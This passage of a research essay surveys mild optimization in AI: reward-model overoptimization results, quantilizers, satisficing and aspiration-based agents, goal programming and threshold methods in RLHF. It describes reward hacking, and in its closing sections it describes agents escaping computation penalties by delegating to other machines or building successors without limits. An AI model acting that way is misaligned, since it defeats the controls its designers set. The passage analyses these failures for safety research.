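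Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, with five training runs for each setting. In the RLHF environment, a large reward model represented the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The original model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which developers usually cannot measure as easily.

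A larger difference appeared in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the small changes added up, as they do with repeated quantilizing, and the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the actions did not improve on the base policy. Penalizing changes in how often each state and action occurred raised the true reward from about −72,600 to −47,600. Training without any penalty led to a true reward of −599,000.

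### How true reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, is the standard early measurement of what happens when developers optimize too hard against a reward model. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so the three researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments, optimized against the proxies with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward. With both methods, the gold reward eventually fell.

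For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward follows the curve

- R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. The gain is back to zero at ln d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times as large as at the peak and the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large.

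*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for this exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments also varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

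*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for best-of-N, the expected true reward can change direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem allows steady improvement if high scores remain a good guide to quality.

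In one experiment, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy score matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The experiment compared best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses, with a softer rule tuned to the problem, which picks among the N responses at random but favors higher scores. Even when the proxy was wrong in this way for only the top 5% of responses, the softer rule did noticeably better from about 50 draws on, with an expected true reward about 10% higher.

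In the second experiment, a gold reward model scored 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and much smaller proxy models were trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In runs where the true reward rose and then fell, choosing the right N or the right amount of randomness kept it at its peak. But Khalaf and colleagues have to measure the true reward on a sample of responses to find that setting. Taylor's guarantee doesn't require this measurement, but it also can't be used to find the peak.

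Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replaced the gold reward model with a check of whether the answer was correct. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three sets of reasoning problems and drew up to 512 responses per problem. They also tested a penalty for unusual responses. To measure how unusual a response is, they trained a second network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features, and used the size of its prediction error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

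| Problems | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the varied reasoning problems, picking the highest-scoring of 512 responses almost never gave a correct answer. This is consistent with the quantilizer's guarantee. Even if only 1% of single responses were wrong, a set of 512 would include at least one wrong response about 99% of the time, and a bad enough reward model could pick a wrong response whenever the set included one.

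Combining the penalty with the reward model worked best only on GSM8K, the source of the responses that trained the second network. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and taking the most typical response gave more correct answers. Using the reward model's preferences seems to have reduced accuracy there at N = 512, although a stronger reward model might not have this effect. Yu and colleagues argue that penalizing each unusual response is better than limiting how far the whole distribution of chosen responses can move, because a limit on the distribution also holds back unusual responses that are good. A quantilizer has the same drawback, since its cap applies equally to good and bad rare responses.

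## AI systems built to reach targets

A quantilizer treats a higher score as better, even though it doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. Other methods give a system a level to reach or a range to stay in, so going beyond that has no value.

Satisficing bandit algorithms use targets to reduce the number of trials, not to improve safety. In a bandit problem, an algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown. Standard algorithms keep testing the options to find the best one, while a satisficing algorithm stops once there is strong evidence that one option meets an aspiration level. Suppose two options succeed 70% and 71% of the time. Telling them apart by two standard errors takes about 17,000 trials of each, but fewer than 100 trials are enough to show by the same standard that the first succeeds more than 60% of the time. An option that meets the aspiration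 level may still have harmful side effects.

Thresholded multi-objective reinforcement learning applies targets to sequences of decisions judged on several measures. In a common version, the designers rank the measures and set a threshold for each one except the last. The agent compares actions on the first measure, treating any value above the threshold as equal to the threshold, and uses the next measure only to break ties. This method applies preemptive goal programming with one-sided targets to estimates of future reward.

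Such an agent can go wrong if it ignores the rewards it has already received. Suppose it needs 10 units of the first measure and has 8. It can get either 2 more units along with 5 units of the second measure, or 10 more units and none of the second. If it compares only future rewards with the threshold of 10, it takes the 10 units, although 2 would have met the target and come with 5 units of the second measure. Designers can prevent this by including the running total in the agent's description of its situation, or by updating the target after every step.

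### Passing an aspiration from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a planner that updates its target in this way. The planner has a model of its environment that lists the possible states, the actions, and the probability of each next state. Every step adds an amount to each of several measures, such as pieces of fruit and euros spent. The designers specify an aspiration set, which is a convex set of acceptable expected totals, rather than saying which measures should be high or low. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its points.

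In their example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c euros, the aspiration set is:

- o ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0
- o + a = 10
- c ≤ 10

An AI system's target can be a set of acceptable outcomes. For example, the set might include buying ten oranges for €9 and buying three oranges and seven apples for €10. Because the set already contains the acceptable trade-offs, nobody has to decide how many apples an orange is worth.

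The planner must compute which expected totals are attainable from each state. It works backward from the end of the task, where nothing more can be added. One step earlier, an action's attainable totals are what the step adds plus what is attainable afterwards, averaged over the possible next states. Because the agent may choose among actions at random, a state's attainable totals are all the weighted averages of its actions' attainable totals.

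The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It gives each candidate action its own aspiration set, which must lie within that action's attainable totals.
2. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the average of their sets lies within the current aspiration set, and draws one action.
3. It carries out the action and observes the next state.
4. It adopts an attainable aspiration set for that state. The rule for choosing this set ensures that, averaged over all the states that could have followed, the amounts added plus the new sets lie within the action's set.

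The agent never adopts an aspiration it cannot meet, and the averages always stay within the previous set. The expected total for the whole task therefore falls within the original aspiration set.

In a hypothetical example with one measure, a robot has to buy an average of 10 pieces of fruit from either a market stall or a wholesaler. The stall is equally likely to have 12 pieces or 4, so the robot can attain any average from 0 to 8 there. The wholesaler sells any quantity from 12 to 20. Neither place allows an average of 10, so the algorithm moves the aspiration to the nearest attainable value for each, 8 for the stall and 12 for the wholesaler. The robot then chooses between them with equal probability.

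If the robot goes to the stall, its aspiration of 8 becomes 12 when the stall has 12 pieces and 4 when the stall has 4. Overall, it buys 12 pieces three quarters of the time and 4 pieces the rest, so it averages 10 but never buys 10. An agent that isn't maximizing its total can still take extreme actions along the way. This robot empties the stall on every visit, because the nearest attainable value is at the end of the range.

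A wider aspiration gives the robot more choice. Suppose any average from 9 to 11 is acceptable. If the sets for the two actions keep this width, they become 6 to 8 and 12 to 14, and the robot must choose each action with equal probability. If the robot shrinks them to the single values 8 and 12, it can visit the stall with any probability from 25% to 75%. Shrinking the sets gives the robot more freedom now but less later, and Dima and colleagues propose a schedule that spreads this freedom over the whole task.

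With several measures, the exact attainable sets can have very complicated shapes. The planner replaces each one with a simplex, which is a triangle for two measures and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner gives the expected totals under one reference policy, which is a fixed rule for acting. For a single measure, one reference policy minimizes it and the other maximizes it, so the planner still has to work out how to maximize the measure to find the upper end of its range.

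An "at least" target is the special case in which the aspiration set extends up to the maximum, so the agent starts as a satisficer. As its aspiration sets shrink, however, their upper ends can fall below what is still attainable, which can prevent the agent from maximizing later in the task.

### Choosing among acceptable actions

At each step, the planner can pick one candidate freely from all the available actions. The other candidates offset it, as the wholesaler offsets the stall, and the algorithm gives the free candidate the highest probability that the aspiration allows. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom to favor actions that:

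- keep the variance of the final totals low
- resemble a default policy, such as one learned from people
- lead to states with a low "disordering potential"

The disordering potential measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent acted to make it as unpredictable as possible. In a state with a low potential, even an agent that malfunctioned could not cause much disorder. If H(s, a) is the greatest unpredictability that can follow action a in state s, the potential of the state is

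- H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a)), summed over all actions a

Suppose one action leads to a room with two exits and another to a hall with eight, and the task ends at any exit. The room's potential is ln 2, or about 0.7, and the hall's is ln 8, or about 2.1. This criterion works against the tendency to keep options open that Turner and Tadepalli studied.

Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimizing these criteria, because optimizing a safety measure can also have unintended consequences. They suggest making an action's probability proportional to exp(−βg), where g is a weighted sum of the criteria and β sets how strongly g affects the probability. If the disordering potential is the only criterion and β is 1, the room gets a probability of 80% and the hall, the riskier choice, gets 20%.

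They also argue that choosing at random is itself a safety measure, since a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". That depends on what the acceptable actions are. Random choice gave little protection in the case of the car-painting agent, because only ten of its 1,000 passing plans were ordinary.

The two published tests do not examine the safety criteria. In one, an illustration on a five-by-five grid, the agent made ten moves and each square added random amounts to two measures. The aspiration set shrank smoothly to a point inside the original set. The other test measured how many attempts it takes to find suitable reference policies in randomly generated environments. For every number of measures d from one to eight, the average number of attempts over 1,000 simulations was below 2d + 1. This is good evidence that the setup stays manageable as measures are added,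 at least in such environments.

### What the guarantee covers

The planner's guarantee requires an accurate model with finitely many states, in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. Any task with a deadline can meet the last condition if the description of each state includes the time. An accurate model is much harder to get. In preliminary experiments by Dima and colleagues with one measure, reinforcement learning seemed able to estimate the reference policies without a full model, but errors in those estimates would weaken the guarantee.

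The guarantee also covers only averages. An agent could toss a coin and buy either nothing or 20 oranges for €20. On average it would buy 10 oranges for €10, which is inside the aspiration set, but neither outcome is. Favoring low variance makes such a gamble less likely but does not rule it out.

The designers can exclude the coin toss by setting a target for the probability of success. They define a measure that is 1 if the agent ends up with ten pieces of fruit for at most €10, and 0 otherwise. The average of this measure is the probability of success, and they can require it to be at least 95%. The coin toss fails this requirement, which is called a chance constraint. As in the plant example, the constraint gives no reason to buy safeguards beyond the required level.

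### Thresholds in training

Developers can also use targets when they train a language model, to keep the reward model's score from rising past the point where quality starts to fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this the proxy point and use it as the target in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched what the person had actually said. The other was 1 if the line had the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question, and 0 if it did not. To judge quality, they averaged six automatic measures of wording and variety.

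The researchers first trained models to maximize one reward at a time, ten runs in all, and recorded both rewards and the quality score. They then fitted a surface to these results and took its highest point as the joint proxy point. It was 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, so about 48% of the lines should match the person's intent. These values differed from those they found for each reward separately because the two rewards are correlated.

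With these targets, they compared five ways of training:

| Training rule | Quality of responses |
|---|---|
| Maximize a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, staying close to the original model | Below the two best |
| Minimize the squared deviations from both targets, with fixed weights | Below the two best |
| Stay as close as possible to the original model, with both rewards at least at their targets | Second best at the end |
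| Maximize the weighted sum, with neither reward above its target | Below the two best, with unstable training |
| Stay as close as possible to the original model, with both rewards exactly at their targets | Best at the end, by a small margin |

The second rule is a goal program with squared penalties. The last three rules adjust the weights during training. Under the exact-target rule, if METEOR is at 0.20, its weight rises until the score approaches 0.23. If the score goes above 0.23, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

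The best rule penalizes scores both above and below the target, because a score above it suggests that the reward model no longer tracks quality. The plant's managers had no reason to penalize profit above their target.

The exact-target rule was sensitive to where the targets were set. Setting them 10% lower sped up early progress but reduced final quality. Setting them 10% higher also reduced quality, because the model kept optimizing the rewards after they stopped being useful. When training lasted three times as long, quality held up better with targets at the proxy point than under the fixed weighted sum.

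Finding the targets took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the targets during a single run of twice the usual length, which got good results with far less computation. Both approaches still require developers to measure quality from time to time, which is expensive if people have to judge it. The experiment used only one small model and two rewards, and the researchers chose the quality measures so that over-optimization would occur. It shows that targets can help when a proxy fails in this way, but not how often real reward models fail like this.

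### When the score holds still and quality does not

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a larger model, Alpaca-7B. A gold reward model served as the judge, and three smaller reward models trained on its labels served as proxies. The constraint kept the proxy's score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy's score alone may not show when over-optimization begins.

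This makes sense because very different responses can have the same score. Even when the average stays at the threshold, training can replace good responses with bad ones that get the same score from the reward model. But the version Dai and colleagues describe keeps the reward below the threshold, so it may be closer to the unstable rule in the table than to the best one, and the test may understate what thresholds can do.

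Their own method, BSPO, limits which responses the model explores rather than how high it scores. It uses the reward model's training data to predict which tokens, or pieces of text, could come next. If a response contains a token the data do not support, BSPO gives that token the lowest possible value. Otherwise it maximizes reward as usual.

Reward models score unfamiliar responses poorly. In one comparison, the smaller reward model agreed with the gold model on about 76% of pairs of familiar responses but only 58% of pairs with unsupported tokens. BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three reward models. But it assumes the reward model is accurate on familiar responses, and if it isn't, BSPO will optimize the error.

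The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists several ways to limit over-optimization, including bounding the reward signal, keeping the model closer to the original, and stopping training early when warning signs appear. Stopping early is simpler than setting thresholds, but Moskovitz and colleagues note that it works poorly with several rewards, since each may stop tracking quality at a different time. *The Perfect Blend* (2024), from researchers at Meta, proposes a constrained method for training on many tasks at once, where developers otherwise choose the weights largely by intuition.

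### Thresholds while a model writes

A threshold can also guide a trained language model as it generates text, without further training. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. The method is based on Simon's idea of satisficing.

To find a threshold, the researchers generated 20 responses to each test prompt, and a reward model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher as harmless. The researchers concluded that −12 was good enough and that there was little need to maximize the score.

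SITAlign works one token at a time. It considers ten possible next tokens and estimates the rewards that the finished response would get after each. If D is a token's original probability, Q₁ its expected helpfulness and Q₂ its expected harmlessness, the new probability is proportional to

- D × exp((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β)

Here β controls how closely the model keeps to its original probabilities, and λ is the weight on harmlessness. The method sets λ to zero if the average harmlessness already exceeds the threshold, and otherwise estimates the weight needed to reach it.

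Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first and β is 1. The first has an expected helpfulness of 2 and an expected harmlessness of −16, and the second has 1 and −8. With λ = 0, the first token has a 73% probability, and the average harmlessness is about −13.8. Raising λ to 0.125 makes the tokens equally likely and brings the average to −12.

The model still picks the first token half the time, although that token's expected harmlessness is well below the threshold. This weakens the argument for the method, because the evidence for the −12 threshold came from individual responses that scored at least −12, but the constraint applies only to the average.

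The paper compares SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted combination of rewards. GPT-4 judged how often each method's responses were at least as good as the original model's. On prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, SITAlign's rate for helpfulness was 22.3% better than MOD's, and SITAlign met its harmlessness target of 50%. In a similar test with humor as the second reward, SITAlign improved helpfulness by about 10%.

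MOD did better on the rewards that SITAlign only had to keep above a threshold, so the results show a different trade-off more than a better method. SITAlign gives up harmlessness above the threshold in exchange for helpfulness, much as the plant's managers gave up certainty above 95% for expected profit. A similar trade-off may be reasonable for humor, but many people would want a harmlessness rate well above 50%.

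SITAlign also satisfices only on the secondary rewards. It maximizes helpfulness, with a penalty for departing from the original model, so errors in the helpfulness reward can still lead it to choose worse responses. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

### Language models asked to stay within bounds

A seemingly simpler approach is to tell a language model what the target is. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how models handle such goals over many steps. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain the motivation in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. Much of the discussion about runaway maximizers had concerned reinforcement learning agents, and they wanted to know whether the problem was still relevant.

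The tests include using a resource sustainably and keeping one or several quantities near a healthy level, as a body does with its temperature. At each step, the model receives the current values and a written report of its reward. The healthy-level tasks have two-sided goals, with the reward highest at the target and falling on either side.

In another test, the model must balance goals with diminishing returns. In an invented example, 100 units of effort are divided between two goods, and the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Splitting the effort equally gives a total value of about 14.1, whereas putting it all into one good gives 10. A model that pursues a single good without limit therefore does badly even by the reward it observes.

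Models that did well at first later failed in systematic ways that resembled runaway optimization. These failures occurred well before the task record filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so a lack of space does not explain them.

The cause of these failures is harder to establish. A model that repeated its earlier pattern of actions could overshoot a target without maximizing anything. The tests also used simplified written observations, and newer models may do better. Still, the failures are a good reason not to rely on a written instruction alone when a limit matters. If the limited quantity can be measured, software outside the model can block any action that would push that quantity past the limit.

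## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

We can test every rule in the same way on the plant from the earlier sections, because its machines start to break down above 90 hours and no rule's model includes that cost. In the table, the tight targets are a profit of at least 320 and emissions of at most 80, and no plan can meet both. The loose targets lower the required profit to 240.

| Rule | Plan (x, y) | Machine hours | Omitted breakdown cost | Profit after that cost |
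|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximize profit | (20, 60) | 100 | 100 | 260 |
| Goal programming, tight targets, equal weights | (44, 12) | 100 | 100 | 212 |
| Goal programming, tight targets, minimax | (42.9, 14.3) | 100 | 100 | 214.3 |
| Goal programming, tight targets, profit weighted 3 | (40, 20) | 100 | 100 | 220 |
| Goal programming or satisficing, loose targets | (30, 15) | 75 | 0 | 240 |
| The same | (40, 0) | 80 | 0 | 240 |
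| The same | (45, 10) | 100 | 100 | 210 |
| The same | (50, 0) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reference-point method, loose targets | (45.7, 0) | 91.4 | 14.3 | 260 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | (10, 70) with 80% probability, otherwise (20, 60) | 92 on average | 20 on average | 324 on average |

With the tight targets, goal programming protects the plant from breakdowns no better than maximizing profit does. The quantilizer has the highest profit, but it ranks plans by profit alone, and its plans emit 216 on average. Unlike the other rules, it uses a record of past plans in which breakdowns were rare, which keeps its expected breakdown cost to 20 or less.

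With the loose targets, the result depends on which passing plan the plant adopts. The passing plans form a region with four corners, two of which cause no breakdowns and two of which cause breakdowns costing 100. The simplex method returns a corner, so the plant would bear either the whole cost or none of it. If the managers picked a point in the region uniformly at random, they would exceed 90 hours about 40% of the time, at an average cost of about 19.

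### Slack as protection

An attainable profit target does not necessarily protect the plant. With emissions of at most 80, the plant can earn up to 284 within 90 machine hours and up to 312 within 100. It can meet a profit target of 300, but only by running for at least 95.7 hours, which costs 57 in breakdowns. Managers who don't know about the breakdowns cannot calculate the figure of 284. They can only set the target well below 312 and hope it is low enough.

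The choice among passing plans also must not favor extremes. Operations researchers call (30, 15) inefficient because (50, 0) earns 60 more and emits 25 less. But the 25 idle hours at (30, 15), a defect in the model, protect the factory against breakdowns. With breakdowns included, (30, 15) earns 240 and (50, 0) earns only 200, below the target it appeared to exceed. The extra priority level that restores efficiency would therefore move the plant from a plan that meets its target to one that misses it.

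Penalizing overshoot is one way to stop the rule from favoring extremes. *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, part of a series on AI agents that do not maximize, distinguishes the goal of making an expected total equal to a target from the goal of making it at least as large, since an agent with the second goal may still maximize. If the plant's managers want a profit of exactly 240 with emissions of at most 80, every qualifying plan uses between 74 and 80 hours, and none causes breakdowns. The target still has to be low. Without an emissions limit, both (15, 60) and (35, 30) earn exactly 330, and the second costs 100 in breakdowns.

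Slack protects against an omitted harm only if that harm increases with use. If unused material spoils at a cost of 10 per unit, the plan (30, 15) loses 350 because it leaves 35 units unused, while the profit-maximizing plan uses all the material and loses nothing. The quantilizer's guarantee covers both kinds of harm, but it can be too loose to be useful. Past plans would have lost an average of 90 to spoilage, so the guarantee would allow an expected loss of ten times that, or 900, even though the top tenth of those plans use all the material and would lose nothing.

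### Four differences between the rules

Few authors compare these traditions directly. Turner and Tadepalli's result on keeping options open comes closest, covering satisficers and quantilizers but not goal programs. However, its versions of these two rules leave out the order in which a satisficer searches and the record of usual behavior that a quantilizer draws on, which distinguish the rules in practice.

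| Question | Goal programming | Satisficing | Quantilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule limit? | The reward for going past a target | The search | The departure from usual behavior |
| What decides among passing options? | The solver's algorithm, or an added preference | The order of search | A random draw weighted by the base distribution |
| Who sets and revises the level? | The managers, between runs | The chooser, in response to experience | The designers, who set q instead of a target |
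| Can the solver act on the world or change its own design? | No, it only returns a plan | A person can act, but cannot easily change how they think | An AI agent might do both |

The comparison holds best for the way people state their goals. *AISC project SatisfIA AI that satisfies without overdoing it*, a proposal for research on non-maximizing agents, gives the example of asking an AI butler for 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C. The butler may take at most 10 minutes and spend at most $1, and must succeed with at least 95% probability. In operations research terms, these are two goal intervals, two one-sided goals and a chance constraint. *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction*, which describes the same project, lists satisficing and quantilization among related approaches, but not goal programming.

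The two approaches differ more when a target turns out to be unattainable. Goal programming keeps the target the managers set and uses a deviation variable to record how far the result misses it. The project's agent instead adjusts its aspiration. This lets it keep working without supervision, but the butler's owner could end up with cooler tea and no record of the original request unless the designers provided one.

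The rules also differ in what they check. Goal programming and Simon's test check a particular plan against the listed measures, so a plan can pass even if it does great harm on a measure that nobody listed. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but this guarantee applies to the heap and doesn't show whether the particular apple picked is good.

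A linear programming solver has no access to the factory. It returns amounts of A and B, and the managers can reject them, inspect the machines or change the model before production starts. An AI agent that carries out its own plans doesn't give people that chance to step in. It might also build a successor that doesn't share its limits. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, therefore calls for mildness that the agent preserves in anything it builds. Goal programming doesn't need this condition, because the plant's program can only choose amounts of A and B.

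Another difference is that a linear programming solver minimizes the deviations it was given, whereas a trained AI system may not pursue the objective that its developers used in training. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) name the belief that it will the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" and give three reasons why it fails:

- The model cannot represent every possible function.
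- The training data are a finite sample of the situations it will meet.
- Training stops before it finds the best model.

These errors may be small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones. For example, an image classifier that has learned to associate insects with leaves may miss an insect on an unusual background. Similarly, a target used in training could stop matching its intended meaning when the inputs are unfamiliar.

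The project behind the tea example would avoid this by writing the decision algorithm by hand and using learning only to improve the agent's model of the world. Researchers could then prove properties of the algorithm's behavior, as they can with a goal program. A major drawback is that this approach rules out designs in which a single neural network chooses the actions, which is largely how today's language-model agents work.

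### Scarce computation and faulty objectives

Simon's chooser stops searching because computation and information are scarce, and computer scientists still use this argument. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) studies games with numerical costs or rewards and finds that searching for a good enough strategy can be faster than computing the best one. In its tests, a method designed for satisficing was more efficient than optimization and handled larger problems better. *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions* (2026) cites Simon in support of superiorization, which steers a search for feasible points toward better ones without requiring the best. It argues that optimizing may waste time, energy and resources.

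AI safety researchers want a capable system to stop for a different reason, because its objective may be wrong. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper gave the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. More computing power would make the agent better at winning money but would not make it take crashes into account. The glossary in *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction* reflects the same difference, describing satisficing as a practical way to avoid an exhaustive search and quantilization as a way to reduce the impact of errors in estimating utility.

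The essay *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* uses a slot machine to show what happens as search gets cheaper. Each play costs c and prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can cash in only the best ticket, which pays its number. If the best ticket so far is x, one more play raises the payoff by (1 − x)²/2 on average. By the rule for optimal search, the player should stop once this gain is less than c, that is, once x exceeds 1 − √(2c). At a cost of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. It rises to 0.98 if the cost falls a hundredfold, and to 0.998 if the cost falls a hundredfold again. If plays were free, the player would never have a reason to stop.

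Simon expected something similar in business. In his Nobel lecture, he said that decision theory's advice would change as computers became more powerful. His example was formal procedures for deciding when and how much to reorder, which seemed to have significantly reduced American firms' inventories. Inventory is a form of slack. A firm that calculates more precisely how much stock it needs for ordinary fluctuations in demand can save money, but it also holds less stock against events outside its calculations.

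Faults in the objective can become more serious as search improves. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. First, choosing the highest score partly selects for lucky measurement errors. Second, raising the proxy may not improve the real goal. Third, a stronger search can reach extreme cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Fourth, another agent may manipulate the proxy. Testing a weak system may therefore reveal little about a stronger one, just as running the plant for 80 hours would reveal nothing about breakdowns above 90.

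Maier and colleagues use recent theorems to distinguish cases where more optimization helps from cases where it does harm. The theorems apply to options in the top fraction α of proxy scores as α shrinks toward zero, much as a quantilizer's designers might reduce q. Stronger selection remains useful if extreme values are more common in the options' true value than in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the error, selection can stop helping or start to reduce the true value, in some cases without limit.

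Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require an exact description of the true goal. They recommend stopping early to leave a safety margin. Their argument supports caution, but developers can't use it to work out how large the margin should be, just as the plant's managers could not know that they had to stay below 284. The claim that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI is also less certain than the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of reward models, for instance, were consistent with errors that are rarely extreme.

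Simon based his argument on both the effort of search and the difficulty of comparing goals. His job seeker couldn't say how much salary a better climate was worth, a problem closer to the concern in AI safety. Setting a separate minimum for each goal solves that problem, but it doesn't help when a measure is missing from the list. Simon also saw replacing broad goals with measurable subgoals as one of the useful ways to make a hard decision manageable, whereas AI safety researchers see it as a source of danger.

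Philosophers' distinction between instrumental and genuine satisficing fits this difference. In *We Are Optimizers*, an instrumental satisficer accepts a good enough price for a house because time and resources are limited, while a genuine satisficer would accept it even if the time saved had no other use. The paper criticizes the arguments that genuine satisficing is rational. AI designers can want genuine satisficing without settling that debate, because the score they give an agent may be wrong. But an agent that judges everything by that score does not share their reason, so it may have no reason to preserve the limit.

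### Making search expensive on purpose

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes that designers could keep a penalty on search by reducing the agent's score as it uses more computation. The agent would still maximize its score, but stopping at a good enough plan could be the best way to do so. In the slot-machine example, the designers would choose c. The essay suggests that such an agent might have no reason to change its decision rule, since stopping early already maximizes its score.

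This limit on search can work exactly like a quantilizer. If the agent draws plans at random and their scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a threshold of 1 − √(2c) accepts a fraction √(2c) of them, where c is the amount deducted from the score for each plan examined. When c = 0.02, the agent therefore makes the same choice, with the same guarantee, as a quantilizer with q = 0.2. Deliberate limits on search can thus serve the purpose of mild optimization in AI safety, provided that the plans come from a safe source, such as an accurate model of what people do. If the agent instead generates plans with a method that already favors high scores, the guarantee is relative to a distribution that nobody has checked.

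A penalty for computation, like the lamp controller's penalty for resources, fails if the agent can have another machine do the work. Arbital similarly argues that a sufficiently advanced and lazy human would at some point start building an AI because that took less effort than doing the work. An agent that wants to save effort may therefore find delegation especially attractive.

The essay argues that even a flawed penalty on thinking offers some protection against delegation. At first the agent is still penalized for thinking, so it takes one of the first good enough plans it finds. If few of those plans involve delegation, it will probably choose one that doesn't. But the protection weakens as the agent makes more choices. With a 1% chance of delegating at each step, the chance that it has delegated at least once is 63% after 100 steps and more than 99% after 500. Once the agent escapes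 the penalty, the penalty no longer limits its search. A partial escape also makes further escapes more likely, so the essay warns that a mild agent could turn into a maximizer quite suddenly.

In practice, it may be hard to penalize deliberation without also penalizing the computation that carries out the plan. A penalty on all computation would favor simple plans, which are not necessarily safe. But it could help once the task is nearly finished, because the agent might do best to switch itself off if the penalty for any further computation would exceed the gain.

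Developers can also limit search without adding a penalty for it to the agent's score. Maier and colleagues suggest restricting a model's capacity so that optimization cannot continue past a certain point. This is closer to Simon's original situation than a penalty is, because his chess player was unable to examine every move, rather than penalized for each one he examined. A flaw in the score would not remove such a limit, though an agent with access to other computers might still get around it.
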